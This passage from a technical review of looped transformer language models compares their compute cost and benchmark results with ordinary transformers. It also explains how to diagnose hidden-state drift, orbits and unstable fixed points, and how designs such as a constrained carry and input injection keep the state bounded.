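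| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

The largest Parcae gains 2.99 points on Core. The paper's abstract also gives Parcae "a relative quality of up to 87.5%" of a transformer twice its size. That figure comes from the 770-million model and measures how much of the gap to the next transformer it closes:

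$$\frac{25.07 - 22.42}{25.45 - 22.42} \approx 87.5\%$$

The same model closes only 52% of the gap in perplexity. The 1.3-billion-parameter transformer also trained on more data than the smaller Parcae, 104 billion tokens compared with 61.6 billion.

Parcae needs considerably more computation than a transformer with the same weights. At 1.3 billion weights and eight updates, each token passes through 8 + 8 × 8 + 8 = 80 layers instead of 24, or about 3.3 times as many. Training multiplies the cost by less, because the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, covers only the last four updates. If a layer costs 2 units forwards and 4 backwards, then

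$$\text{Parcae: } 48 \times 6 + 32 \times 2 = 352, \qquad \text{transformer: } 24 \times 6 = 144$$

Training Parcae therefore takes about 2.4 times as much layer arithmetic per token. (This leaves out the output head and the part of attention whose cost grows with the length of the text.)

Yao and colleagues avoided the problem of the one-update baseline by training a separate model for each number of updates. At 140 million weights, ARLoop's perplexity fell from 18.26 with one update to 17.30 with two, 16.38 with three, 16.03 with four and 15.84 with five. At 370 million, it fell from 13.32 with one update to 11.99 with four. Perplexity fell similarly with ordinary connections between layers, from 18.37 with one update to 16.34 with five at the smaller size. Most of the improvement therefore comes from looping, and ARLoop's connections add a smaller amount.

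### Equal work per token

An ordinary model with more layers can use the same amount of computation per token as a looped model, but each of its layers has separate weights. In Yao and colleagues' test, six layers looped four times reached a perplexity of 16.03, while 24 separate layers trained on the same text reached 13.65. Compared with a single pass through six layers, looping reduced the loss a little under half as much as using 24 separate layers did.

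Zhu and colleagues also found that separate layers outperformed looped ones in every run of a larger comparison, with each model trained on 20 billion tokens and scored by its average over six benchmarks. With four updates, the model with separate layers scored 3.9 points higher at the smallest looped-model size they tabulate and 2.5 points higher when the looped model had 1.3 billion weights. The model with separate layers had about four times as many layer weights as the looped one. They write in their introduction that looped models can outperform larger ordinary ones trained on the same data, but in this experiment the larger models always scored higher.

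Huginn provides a rougher comparison at a much larger scale. Geiping and colleagues compared it with a 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model that took a similar amount of compute to train, after both had trained on the same number of tokens. OLMo scored much higher on MMLU, a knowledge test (59.5 against 31.4). Huginn scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (12.6 against 5.7), and on HumanEval, a programming test (23.2 against 17.7). These results are consistent with looping adding reasoning ability without adding storage, but the models also trained on different mixtures of text, which could explain the pattern too.

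These results therefore give little reason to prefer a loop when there is enough memory for the larger model. A loop makes more sense when memory is scarce, for example on a phone.

### Equal training budgets

When a model's size and training compute are fixed, using more updates means training on less text. Prairie and colleagues trained 54 looped models to find the best balance, then compared the results with versions that used a single update and so trained on more text.

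| Weights | Budget (10¹⁸ operations) | Best number of updates | Core, looped | Core, one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

At small budgets, training on more text usually helps more than looping. Looping does better at the largest budget for each model size, perhaps because a small model gains less and less from further text. Prairie and colleagues report that looping raises Core by 1.2 to 2.0 points, but that range covers only the rows with budgets of 16, 64 (for the smaller model) and 128. They also found that the best looped models had lower loss at equal budgets, but their benchmark scores weren't always higher.

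The best number of updates grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.78. A tenfold larger budget therefore calls for about 2.5 times as many updates and six times as many tokens. (The product is more than ten because only the middle third of the model repeats, so doubling the updates less than doubles the cost.) The fitted loss has the form

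$$L = E + X \cdot N(\mu)^{-x} + Y \cdot D^{-y}$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of updates in training, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $N(\mu)$ is the number of weights the model would have if every repetition had its own. Both power terms shrink towards zero as updates and data increase, so $E$ is the lowest loss a model of that size can approach. For 140 million weights the fit gives $E = 2.662$, a perplexity of 14.3. The ordinary 770-million transformer reached 13.08. If the formula holds that far beyond the tested range, no amount of looping and text would bring the small model level with it.

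These experiments don't compare a looped model with a larger ordinary model on the same budget. Prairie and colleagues leave the balance between weights, data and updates to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether extra computation is better used for more updates or more weights.

### Why doubling the updates soon buys almost nothing

Once training is over, the number of updates $T$ can still vary. For Parcae, the loss then follows

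$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z e^{-zT}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the level at which the loss flattens out, $Z$ sets how far above that level it starts, and $z$ sets how fast the difference shrinks. With the illustrative constants $L_\infty = 2.95$, $Z = 0.8$ and $z = 0.9$, the formula comes close to the losses Prairie and colleagues measured for their 140-million-parameter model, which were 3.28 after one update, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight.

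| Updates | Loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.275 | |
| 2 | 3.082 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 2.972 | 0.110 |
| 8 | 2.951 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 2.950 | 0.0006 |

Each update multiplies the remaining difference by $e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.41. After eight updates, 0.0006 remains, which is the most that further updates could gain. Going from 8 to 16 updates still raises layer applications in this model from 20 to 36. The difference shrinks by the same factor at each update, as it does in the one-number update with a carry below 1. Prairie and colleagues suggest a connection between the two but call it speculative.

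Training with more updates lowers $L_\infty$, but the loss then approaches $L_\infty$ more slowly as the model runs more updates. In the combined formula that Prairie and colleagues fit across models, the exponent is $-zT/\mu$, so the approach depends on the fraction of the trained depth that the model runs. A model trained with 12 updates needs about three times as many as one trained with four to get equally close to its own best loss. Getting better results from more updates therefore requires training with more updates and then running them on every token.

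The combined formula predicts the loss of new models to within about 1%. For a loss of 2.95, that is an error of about 0.03, which is more than the whole gain from increasing the number of updates from four to eight. When the researchers replaced the predicted floor with the loss measured at the trained depth, the error fell to between 0.10% and 0.17%. A builder can therefore use the formula to judge when to stop adding updates, after measuring the loss at the trained depth.

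ARLoop doesn't improve beyond its trained depth either. Yao and colleagues took models trained with up to four updates, added the few new weights that later updates needed, and trained those weights on 500 million tokens. Perplexity still stopped improving after four updates. They also found that varying the number of updates during training made perplexity worse at four updates. At 140 million weights, a model always trained with four updates reached a perplexity of 16.07, while models trained with a random number up to four reached 16.52 and 16.69.

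Ouro's accuracy falls beyond the trained depth, so a formula that only levels off can't describe it. Parcae's varied training depths and bounded state may both help prevent this drop.

### Comparisons with models from other developers

The most impressive results for looped models come from comparisons between models that differ in almost every respect. Zhu and colleagues compare the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion weights. Ouro scores higher on GSM8K (78.9 to 72.9) and on MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems (82.4 to 59.6), but lower on MMLU (67.4 to 73.2). Ouro applies its weights four times, making about 5.6 billion weight applications per token, so it uses more computation per token than Qwen. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight application, however, its training took only about 40% as much arithmetic as training Qwen on 36 trillion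 tokens. The last stages of Ouro's training were also rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this data from that of the loop.

Ouro's four updates would normally make its attention cache four times larger. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last update's entries while the model generates text left its GSM8K score almost unchanged and lowered its MATH500 score by two points. Keeping only the first update's entries reduced the GSM8K score from 78.9 to 18.7.

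The 1.2-billion-parameter ARLoop beats Huginn on all eight of Yao and colleagues' benchmarks, scoring 63.1 against 26.1 on GSM8K, with about a twelfth of the training computation and three updates instead of 32. It also slightly outperforms Qwen3.5-2B, which trained on 72 times as many tokens, but does much worse than Ouro in mathematics and programming. Yao and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data or report this model's results with other numbers of updates. The scores therefore show that a looped model can be competitive, but not how much the loop contributed.

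A smaller model in the same paper shows how much the rest of the training recipe matters. It has 0.6 billion weights, ordinary connections between layers and three updates. After 180 billion tokens it scored 35.7 on GSM8K. Huginn scored 5.1 after the same number of tokens, despite having almost six times the weights and using far more computation. This 30-point difference is much larger than the seven points Huginn gained over its ordinary twin.

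### The distance to frontier models

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the controlled comparisons were done at an even smaller scale. The largest equal-budget test used 1.28 × 10²⁰ operations, while training the smaller Ouro model took more than 2,000 times as many.

The results also show no clear trend with size. Parcae's advantage on Core over a transformer with the same number of weights grew from 1.0 point at 140 million weights to 3.0 at 1.3 billion, while its advantage in perplexity shrank from 11% to 4%. Separate layers' lead over Ouro's loop narrowed as models grew, but only in runs of 20 billion tokens. Prairie and colleagues leave open whether Parcae would still compare well at large budgets.

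Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers after its main training. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Ouro in two ways, and neither improved on the version they already had. One attempt varied the number of updates and was hampered by fast text-generation software, which assumes a fixed number of layers per token. The other fixed the number of updates at four and trained normally. They think it may have failed because such small models had little left to learn after fine-tuning.

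## Recognising drift and other failures

Extra updates can make a looped model worse, as they do for Ouro after the fourth or fifth, but the falling score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The hidden state may be growing without limit, moving in an orbit, or settling at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer. It may also be drifting, moving a little further with each update from the region where the model decodes it correctly. Distinguishing all four failures takes more than one kind of measurement.

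### Bounded, settled and correct

A hidden state is bounded if its size stays below some limit no matter how many updates run, and correct if the model decodes the right answer from it. A settled state is also bounded, but otherwise none of these three properties implies another.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from small recursive models that solve logic puzzles on a grid, each run for 512 or 2,048 updates. In this table, "last step" means the distance the state moved in its final update, divided by the state's norm (its length as a vector).

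| Puzzle | Behaviour of the state | Last step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | settled | 0.0000002 | wrong |
| Tapa | repeats every 7 updates | 0.13 | wrong |
| Light-Up | repeats every 3 updates | 0.29 | correct |
| Nurikabe | moves irregularly | 0.26 | wrong |
| Heyawake | moves irregularly | 0.026 | correct |

On one Sudoku, the model settled on a wrong grid. The grid obeyed the rules for rows, columns and boxes, but the model had changed a digit that the puzzle supplied. On another Sudoku, it settled just as firmly on the right answer.

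These examples don't show how common each case is. Shi and colleagues also classified the 4,320 puzzles that one trained Sudoku model still got wrong with an average budget of 6,400 updates per puzzle. The hidden state had settled on only 239 of these puzzles and was still moving irregularly on 4,073.

A state can also look settled for a while and then move away. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes a puzzle for which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model has two fixed points, one right and one wrong, each of which attracts the states nearest to it. The model solves the puzzle in one or two steps when it starts near the right one, but it can stay trapped for a long time or forever when it starts near the wrong one. In the model's normal run on this puzzle, the state stayed at the wrong fixed point for several rounds before jumping to the right one.

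Without input injection, a loop's hidden state can lose information about the question as it converges. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that such loops easily reach fixed points when the spectral radius is below 1, but that these fixed points don't depend on the input. The question enters only through the starting state, and an attracting fixed point removes the differences between nearby starting states. Comparing the final states for several different questions reveals this failure.

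### State norm

The norm takes the least computation to measure and is the most direct test for unbounded growth. The loss is a poor substitute. Buehlmaier trained small looped models with no upper limit on the carry. At the lowest learning rate, the state's norm was 4 after eight updates. At the highest, the carry rose to 1.84 and the norm reached 9,570, yet the loss stayed finite. These models normalise the final state before decoding it, which removes most of the evidence of growth from the loss.

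A steady norm shows that the hidden state isn't growing, but the state may still drift, orbit or produce a wrong answer. In Huginn and Ouro, a steady norm is especially weak evidence of stability because both models normalise the state inside the loop, which keeps its norm steady by design.

An average norm can also hide one position where the state has collapsed. Normalisation divides by the spread of a position's values, so a very small spread makes the block extremely sensitive to small changes. When Buehlmaier shrank the state and the injected input until the spread was 0.004, the block could amplify a small change by a factor of about 980. Disturbances grew up to 147-fold over the next eight updates before dying out. Buehlmaier therefore recommends monitoring the smallest spread across positions.

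### Step size and fixed-point residual

The step size is the distance one update moves the state. It equals the fixed-point residual as long as the update rule stays fixed. The terms differ mainly in use. Researchers plot step sizes over a whole run, but compare the final residual with a threshold. Dividing either measure by the state's norm lets them compare states of different sizes.

Small steps don't prove that a state is settling. Suppose update $t$ moves the state by $1/t$, always in the same direction. After 100 updates, the step is only 0.01 and the state has travelled 5.2 units. After 10,000 updates, the step is 0.0001, but the distance has reached 9.8 and will keep growing without limit. To detect this kind of drift, one can compare each state with a much later one.

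Orbits can also pass a loose residual threshold. In Buehlmaier's randomly initialised networks, some orbits had relative residuals of only about 0.0001 after 20,000 updates. A residual that stops falling is a better sign of an orbit. To test for a repeating orbit, Shi and colleagues compared the state with the one $p$ updates later, for periods $p$ up to 64, and required the match to hold for 16 updates in a row. An orbit that wanders without repeating fails this test at every period.

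The cosine of the angle between successive steps is near 1 when the state keeps moving in the same direction and near −1 when it alternates between opposite directions. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) found cosines of about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training, so each step turned about 50 to 60 degrees from the last. The angle alone can't distinguish drift from settling, because a state approaching a fixed point in a straight line also keeps moving in the same direction.

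Averages over a text can hide tokens whose predictions are still changing. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how much each update changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The model was trained with an average of eight updates. At the eighth update, the mean divergence was 0.00054, below Logan's per-token threshold of 0.001, but 10% of the tokens were still above that threshold. By the sixteenth update, only 0.1% were. Content words converged slowest and whitespace fastest.

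Divergence between outputs is a useful check because it measures changes that affect the prediction. It does not detect hidden-state changes that have no effect on the output head's result, and a prediction can stop changing while it is still wrong.

### Why the direction can settle while the norm explodes

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two states. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. If a state doubles in length at every update without turning, the cosine similarity between successive states is still 1.

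A growing state can also keep turning and still look settled. Suppose an update adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a state of norm $n$. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+1}}$$

| Norm before the update | Step size | Step divided by norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

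The update is the same size in every row, but it changes the state's direction less as the state grows. The relative step size also shrinks, but more slowly.

In transformers that use pre-norm, cosine similarity can suggest that the hidden state has converged while its norm keeps growing. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the state and adds its output to the original. The output stays about the same size however large the state becomes, so each addition changes the state's direction less. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in randomly initialised pre-norm models without input injection, where the norm grew without limit.

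Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, uses the change in the hidden state's direction as the main measurement for pre-norm models, because the layers and the output head read only the normalised state, so only its direction affects the answer. In small models trained with exactly two passes through each block, the direction settled when Kolokolov ran more passes, with each change smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor, while the norm kept growing. But by six passes, the loss had risen by 0.5 to 1, which multiplies perplexity by 1.6 to 2.7. Kolokolov attributes this to the state settling in a direction that the output head had not been trained to read.

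Cosine similarity can therefore correctly show that the output head's input has stopped changing, even when the full state is still changing. It should always be reported with the norm, and the loss is still needed to check whether the settled direction is useful.

### Two-dimensional projections

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of states varies most. Plotting the states along the top two is a good way to tell a loop from a straight drift, but in a model with thousands of values per position, a state can look still while it moves in a direction the plot omits.

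The states used to fit the axes also affect what a plot shows. If they come from the whole run, large early movements can determine the axes and hide slow movement later. If they come only from the end, tiny movements can fill the plot. Shi and colleagues fitted each plot's axes to the last 256 states, so the scales differ between plots, and they printed the size of the last step beside each example. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics* instead fitted one set of axes to all the states in a sequence, so that the small arcs within a loop could be compared with the larger jumps between blocks.

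### Spectral radius and operator norm

Buehlmaier uses this matrix to show how far a disturbance's growth in one update (the operator norm) can exceed its eventual rate (the spectral radius):

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9 and every disturbance must die out. The operator norm is about 5.2. A disturbance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) after one update, because the matrix feeds five times the second number into the first. After $t$ updates it is

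$$J^t \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5t \cdot 0.9^{\,t-1} \\ 0.9^{\,t} \end{pmatrix}$$

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the disturbance | 1 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The disturbance grows at first because the factor $t$ increases faster than the power of 0.9 shrinks, and it decays once the power shrinks faster. It reaches 19 times its original length and takes 55 updates to fall below that original length. A model that stops after ten updates would decode the state when the disturbance was near its largest, even though the fixed point is stable.

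Buehlmaier's randomly initialised networks behaved similarly. With a carry of 0.3, the networks that settled had an average operator norm of 1.88 and an average spectral radius of 0.84. With a carry of 0.9, the averages were 1.07 and 0.97. An operator norm above 1 therefore indicates that the state may grow temporarily, but doesn't show that it will fail to settle.

The full Jacobian is usually too large to build, but power iteration can estimate its spectral radius without building it. The method starts with a random vector and repeatedly computes its product with the Jacobian. The factor by which the vector grows with each multiplication approaches the spectral radius. Convergence can be slow. After 40 multiplications from each of two starts, Shi and colleagues had reliable estimates for only 128 of their 239 settled wrong states.

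Causal attention makes the spectral radius easier to calculate. Buehlmaier proves that, because each position reads only itself and earlier positions, the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are exactly those of the smaller Jacobians for each position on its own. One unstable position is therefore enough to push the spectral radius of a whole text above 1. One position's influence on another can still cause temporary growth, which the spectral radius does not measure.

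When the radius is just below 1, the state settles slowly. In Buehlmaier's networks with a carry of 0.9, widening the state from 32 to 256 numbers per position raised the average radius from 0.979 to 0.994. The networks that settled took about 4,800 updates on average, up from 1,200, and the share still in an orbit after 20,000 updates rose from 17% to 29%. At a radius of exactly 1, the linear calculation doesn't determine whether the state settles.

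A hidden state can be stable and still give a wrong answer. Across the 239 Sudoku states that had settled on a wrong answer, the median estimated radius was 0.919. Shi and colleagues disturbed each state 16 times at each of seven strengths, up to random changes about as large as the state itself. No run found a valid solution in the next 64 updates. Every run ended with its original wrong answer, even though at the greatest strength only 6.8% of the states returned to the neighbourhood they had left.

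### Four language models at 128 updates

Blayney and colleagues applied several of these measurements to Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, Parcae 770M and a version of Llama 3.2 1B retrofitted with a loop. They gave each model 256 GSM8K problems with their written solutions and ran 128 updates, far beyond the models' trained depths, which ranged from four updates for Ouro to about 32 for Huginn and the retrofitted Llama.

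One study measured the distance between each looped layer's output at every update and its output at the 128th. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, this distance quickly fell close to zero, while Ouro's outputs kept drifting. The distance is always zero at the 128th update because the output is being compared with itself, so a model shows signs of settling only if the distance approaches zero well before then.

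Ouro also shows that step size alone is not enough to tell whether the state has settled. Its steps shrank to a low level, but the state never reached a fixed point within the run. The experiment can't rule out that the state would settle after thousands of updates, but a builder running only ten or twenty would see the same drift either way.

In the three models that settled, each layer reached its own fixed point. Suppose a loop has two layers, of which one halves a number and the other adds 2. A state of 4 becomes 2 after the halving layer and 4 again after the adding layer. The full update leaves 4 unchanged, but the number still alternates between 2 and 4 inside the loop. Blayney and colleagues call these cyclic fixed points and prove that they always occur when the whole block reaches a fixed point. If layers $B_1$ to $B_k$ return $X$ to itself, applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

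$$B_1(B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(X)))) = B_1(X)$$

so $B_1(X)$ is a fixed point of the same cycle started one layer later. To avoid mistaking this cycle for an orbit, measurements must compare the same layer at successive updates.

When the hidden state settles, attention settles too, because the attention weights are a fixed function of the layer's input. Blayney and colleagues prove that a small change in that input can change the attention pattern only slightly. They also measured how evenly each position spread its attention over earlier ones. In the retrofitted Llama, this measure levelled off in each layer and stayed constant far beyond the trained depth. Ouro's attention patterns were also similar from one update to the next during the first eight updates, but they drifted away at later ones, which a test of only eight updates would have missed.

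Ouro differs from the other three models in too many ways for us to attribute its falling accuracy to drift alone. So Blayney and colleagues trained 140-million-weight Parcae models that differed only in the carry, which they fixed at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, or let the model learn below 1. All the models trained with an average of eight updates and a maximum of 16. With a carry of 1, the state's norm kept growing, perplexity rose beyond the trained depths and the attention patterns drifted. With smaller carries, the norm stayed steady and perplexity stayed consistent. With a carry of 0.25, the attention patterns at up to 128 updates stayed close to those at the sixteenth update. This is good evidence that an unstable carry causes problems beyond the trained depths, at least in small models. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

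They also report spectral radii of 0.24 for Huginn, 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 for retrofitted versions of the language models TinyLlama and OLMo-2. These numbers don't describe the full update, which they write as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

where $R$ contains the transformer layers' nonlinear effect. The reported radii are for $A$ alone. In the one-number example, this is like knowing the carry without the slope of what the layers add. A radius below 1 for $A$ therefore can't establish that the loop settles. For Huginn, the equation doesn't even hold, because the model normalises the state after each layer.

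Li (2026), in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, measured Huginn's full Jacobian after 32 updates and got a very different result. The spectral radius averaged 1.064 over 30 prompts and was above 1 on nine of them, so the average over those nine must have been at least 1.21.

This seems to conflict with evidence that Huginn settles by 128 updates and that only about 0.02% of its tokens fail to settle, as Blayney and colleagues estimate. Several differences may explain the conflict. A single position can put a whole prompt above 1, and some states may not have settled by update 32. Blayney and colleagues also counted a token as settled if its cosine similarity to its final state was at least 0.95 for 90% of the run, which allows some continued movement.

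Compressing a model can change these results. When Li rounded the weights of the layer that feeds Huginn's state back into the loop to four bits each, the mean radius rose to 1.145 and exceeded 1 on all 30 prompts. The rounded model's top token prediction matched the original's only 10.5% of the time. The retrofitted Llama failed differently. After the corresponding layer was rounded, its state moved away from the original model's for about four updates and then stayed at nearly the same distance, as if the fixed point had moved. Rounding the whole loop to four bits reduced the retrofitted Llama's GSM8K accuracy to zero.

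### A model that loses its answer as it settles

Buehlmaier's copying model shows how loosely stability and correctness can be linked. The model had to copy one of 14 symbols from the start of a sequence to the end, across six blank positions. Each position could attend only to itself and the one before, so the symbol moved one position per update and needed seven updates to arrive. Training always used eight updates.

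| Updates | below 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | chance (about 0.07) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.42 | chance |

The state settled 56 to 64 updates after the eighth. By then the model's output layer could no longer recover the symbol, though a separately trained decoder might have. Yet training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to 0.72. At the eighth update, when the model answered perfectly, the radius was 1.24 on one test input and 1.66 on the other. Judging this model by the stability of its final state would therefore have favoured the later updates, at which it failed.

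Buehlmaier also found that the model didn't need the carry to remember the symbol, because the transformer layers could pass the symbol on themselves. Models trained from scratch learned the task with the carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0, although one of the ten runs at 0 failed. But when a model had been trained with a learned carry, setting the carry to zero afterwards cut its accuracy from 1.00 to 0.14. A low carry therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost its memory, but changing the carry after training is likely to cause failure.

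The result changed when training varied the number of updates between 7 and 16. Models with a carry of 0.5 still learned, though less reliably, while those with 0.02 or 0 stayed at chance. With this training, the model with a learned carry answered well across the trained range and got worse outside it.

These models were tiny, with at most 32 numbers per position and four attention heads. The accuracy figures come from 64 test draws per depth, and the trained model's radii come from two inputs. These results show that a loop can settle and lose its answer, but not that this usually happens in language models. Logan's language model, trained with varying numbers of updates, had a loss of 3.20 at eight, 16 and 32 updates, long after most of its tokens had settled.

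### Matching symptoms to measurements

The safest routine is to run the model well beyond its trained depth, decode the state after every update, and record the norm and step size for each token. The pattern in these results can then help researchers choose which more demanding measurement to make.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The loss looks normal at the trained depth but rises beyond it | Growth without limit | Norm after every update, at each position |
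| Cosine similarity is near 1 but the loss rises | A growing norm, or a direction the output head can't read | Norm, cosine similarity and loss together |
| Steps keep shrinking but the output gets worse | Slow drift, or a fixed point without the answer | Distance to a much later state |
| Step size stops falling before it reaches zero | Orbit | Distance between states several updates apart |
| The average has settled but some predictions still change | A minority of slow tokens | KL divergence for each token |
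| A small disturbance grows and then fades | Temporary growth near a stable fixed point | Operator norm and spectral radius |
| The state settles on a wrong answer | A competing fixed point | Restarts from different states, with a check of each answer |
| The answer is right at first and then disappears | An answer that exists only before settling | Accuracy after every update |
| Different questions lead to the same final state | The loop has lost the input | Distance between final states for different questions |
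| A working model fails after compression | A moved or unstable fixed point | Spectral radius and accuracy before and after compression |

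## Keeping the hidden state bounded

An update can enlarge the hidden state through the part of the old state it keeps, the encoded question it injects, or the corrections its layers add. Designers can limit each of these or replace the running sum with a weighted average. Most of these changes add few or no weights. Their main purpose is to let training succeed with many updates.

### Limiting the carry

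Huginn's recurrent block begins by joining the old state and the encoded question end to end and multiplying them by a learned matrix. This has the same effect as giving each vector its own matrix and adding the results, so the layers receive

$$u_t = W_1 h_t + W_2 e$$

If the layers use pre-norm, each one adds a correction to what it receives, and the block returns $u_t$ plus the sum of the corrections. Prairie and colleagues write $A$ for $W_1$, $B$ for $W_2$ and $R$ for that sum:

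$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

The equation is exact, but $R$ is too complicated to analyse, so they drop it. What remains is the one-number update $h_{t+1} = a h_t + c$ with matrices in place of numbers. After $T$ updates it gives

$$h_T = A^T h_0 + (I + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{T-1})\, B e$$

In a direction where $A$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the first term multiplies the starting state by $\lambda^T$. After 100 updates, this factor is about 131 for $\lambda = 1.05$ and about 0.006 for $\lambda = 0.95$, so a small difference in $\lambda$ determines whether the state explodes. The spectral radius of $A$ must therefore be below 1. At exactly 1, the starting state never fades, and the injected question can add the same amount at every update.

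Neither of the two usual ways of injecting the input guarantees this condition. Some models add the question to the state, so the layers receive $h_t + e$ and $A$ is the identity matrix, which has a spectral radius of exactly 1. Others join the two vectors and multiply by a learned matrix, which Prairie and colleagues call concatenation. This leaves $A$ free to take any value. When they tracked $A$ in a pre-norm model of this kind, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while those that converged had stayed below 1.

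Parcae makes such values impossible. Its $A$ is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own carry:

$$a_i = \exp(-\Delta_i \, e^{\ell_i})$$

Training can give $\ell_i$ any value, and $\Delta_i$ is a learned positive step size. The exponent is always negative, so the carry lies between 0 and 1. With $\Delta_i = 0.1$, $\ell_i = 0$ gives a carry of 0.905 and $\ell_i = -3$ gives 0.995. The formula comes from continuous-time systems, where $a_i$ is the fraction of a decaying quantity that remains after a time $\Delta_i$. It takes almost no compute. A diagonal $A$ can't mix the numbers in the state, but the transformer layers still mix them.

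Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae and two concatenation models at five learning rates. One concatenation model used ordinary pre-norm layers, and the other also normalised the state.

| Learning rate | Pre-norm | State normalised | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | trains | trains | trains |
| 0.0004 | diverges | trains | trains |
| 0.0006 | diverges | diverges | trains |
| 0.0008 | diverges | diverges | trains |
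| 0.001 | diverges | diverges | trains |

In a separate test, a 140-million-weight transformer converted into a looped model with unconstrained concatenation diverged during training. Constraining the carry matrix $A$ alone let it train to a loss of 2.97 with eight updates. Parcae's other changes lowered the loss only to 2.95, though they helped much more when the model ran fewer updates. This test is better evidence that an unconstrained $A$ causes divergence than the correlation between divergence and the learned spectral radius. That correlation could also arise if an exploding state pushed $A$ upwards.

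### What a carry below 1 guarantees

Dropping $R$ leaves open whether the corrections could make the state grow even when $A$ can't. In a pre-norm model with fixed weights, they can't do so forever. The layers read a normalised copy of the state, so their corrections have some maximum total length $r$. If $a$ is the largest carry on Parcae's diagonal, then

$$\|h_{t+1}\| \le a\,\|h_t\| + \|Be\| + r$$

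and repeated updates bring the norm down to at most

$$\frac{\|Be\| + r}{1-a}$$

However, this limit can be very high. If $\|Be\| + r$ is 6, the limit is 60 for a carry of 0.9 and 600 for a carry of 0.99. The state may also keep changing below the limit, because whether it settles depends on $R$ as well as $A$.

The limit also depends on the weights, which change during training. Prairie and colleagues' first attempt at a 1.3-billion-weight Parcae trained normally for about 150,000 steps, and then its hidden state exploded, even though the norms of $A$ and $B$ had stayed low. The state's norm jumped at the first hidden-state update and changed little afterwards, so repeating the update wasn't the cause. The researchers traced the jump to one layer in the prelude, which had started producing very large values. These entered the loop through $e$, which appears in the numerator of the limit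 above.

Normalising the prelude's output before injecting it fixed the problem. It also lowered the loss of the models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, but made almost no difference at 770 million and 1.3 billion. Even a bounded loop can receive an unbounded input, so a builder should check the norm of $e$ as well as the norm of the state.

### Supplying the question at every update

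Input injection gives each update direct access to the question, so the model doesn't have to preserve it in the hidden state. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, compared looped models with and without injection. Their larger models had 318 million weights and repeated all 12 of their layers. Without injection, perplexity rose from 43.1 with three updates to 51.4 with six and 3,872 with nine, where training had collapsed. With injection, perplexity was 40.5, 39.6 and 43.4 for the same numbers of updates.

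It's not obvious why this works, because adding $e$ at every update leaves the carry at 1 and, in the linear picture, makes the state grow. Fu and colleagues suggest only that injection reinforces the input signal. Even with injection, the loss of their models spiked temporarily with 12 updates.

Injection matters much less once something else controls the state. Yao and colleagues trained Parcae with and without it. At 140 million weights and five updates, perplexity was 15.96 with injection and 16.01 without. At 370 million weights and three updates, it was 12.30 with injection and 12.31 without. These models start from the embedded question and run only a few updates, so the question has little time to fade. A model that starts from noise, as Huginn does, still needs injection because its starting state contains no information about the question. The experiments also didn't test dozens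 of updates, which would give the question more time to fade.

### Where to normalise

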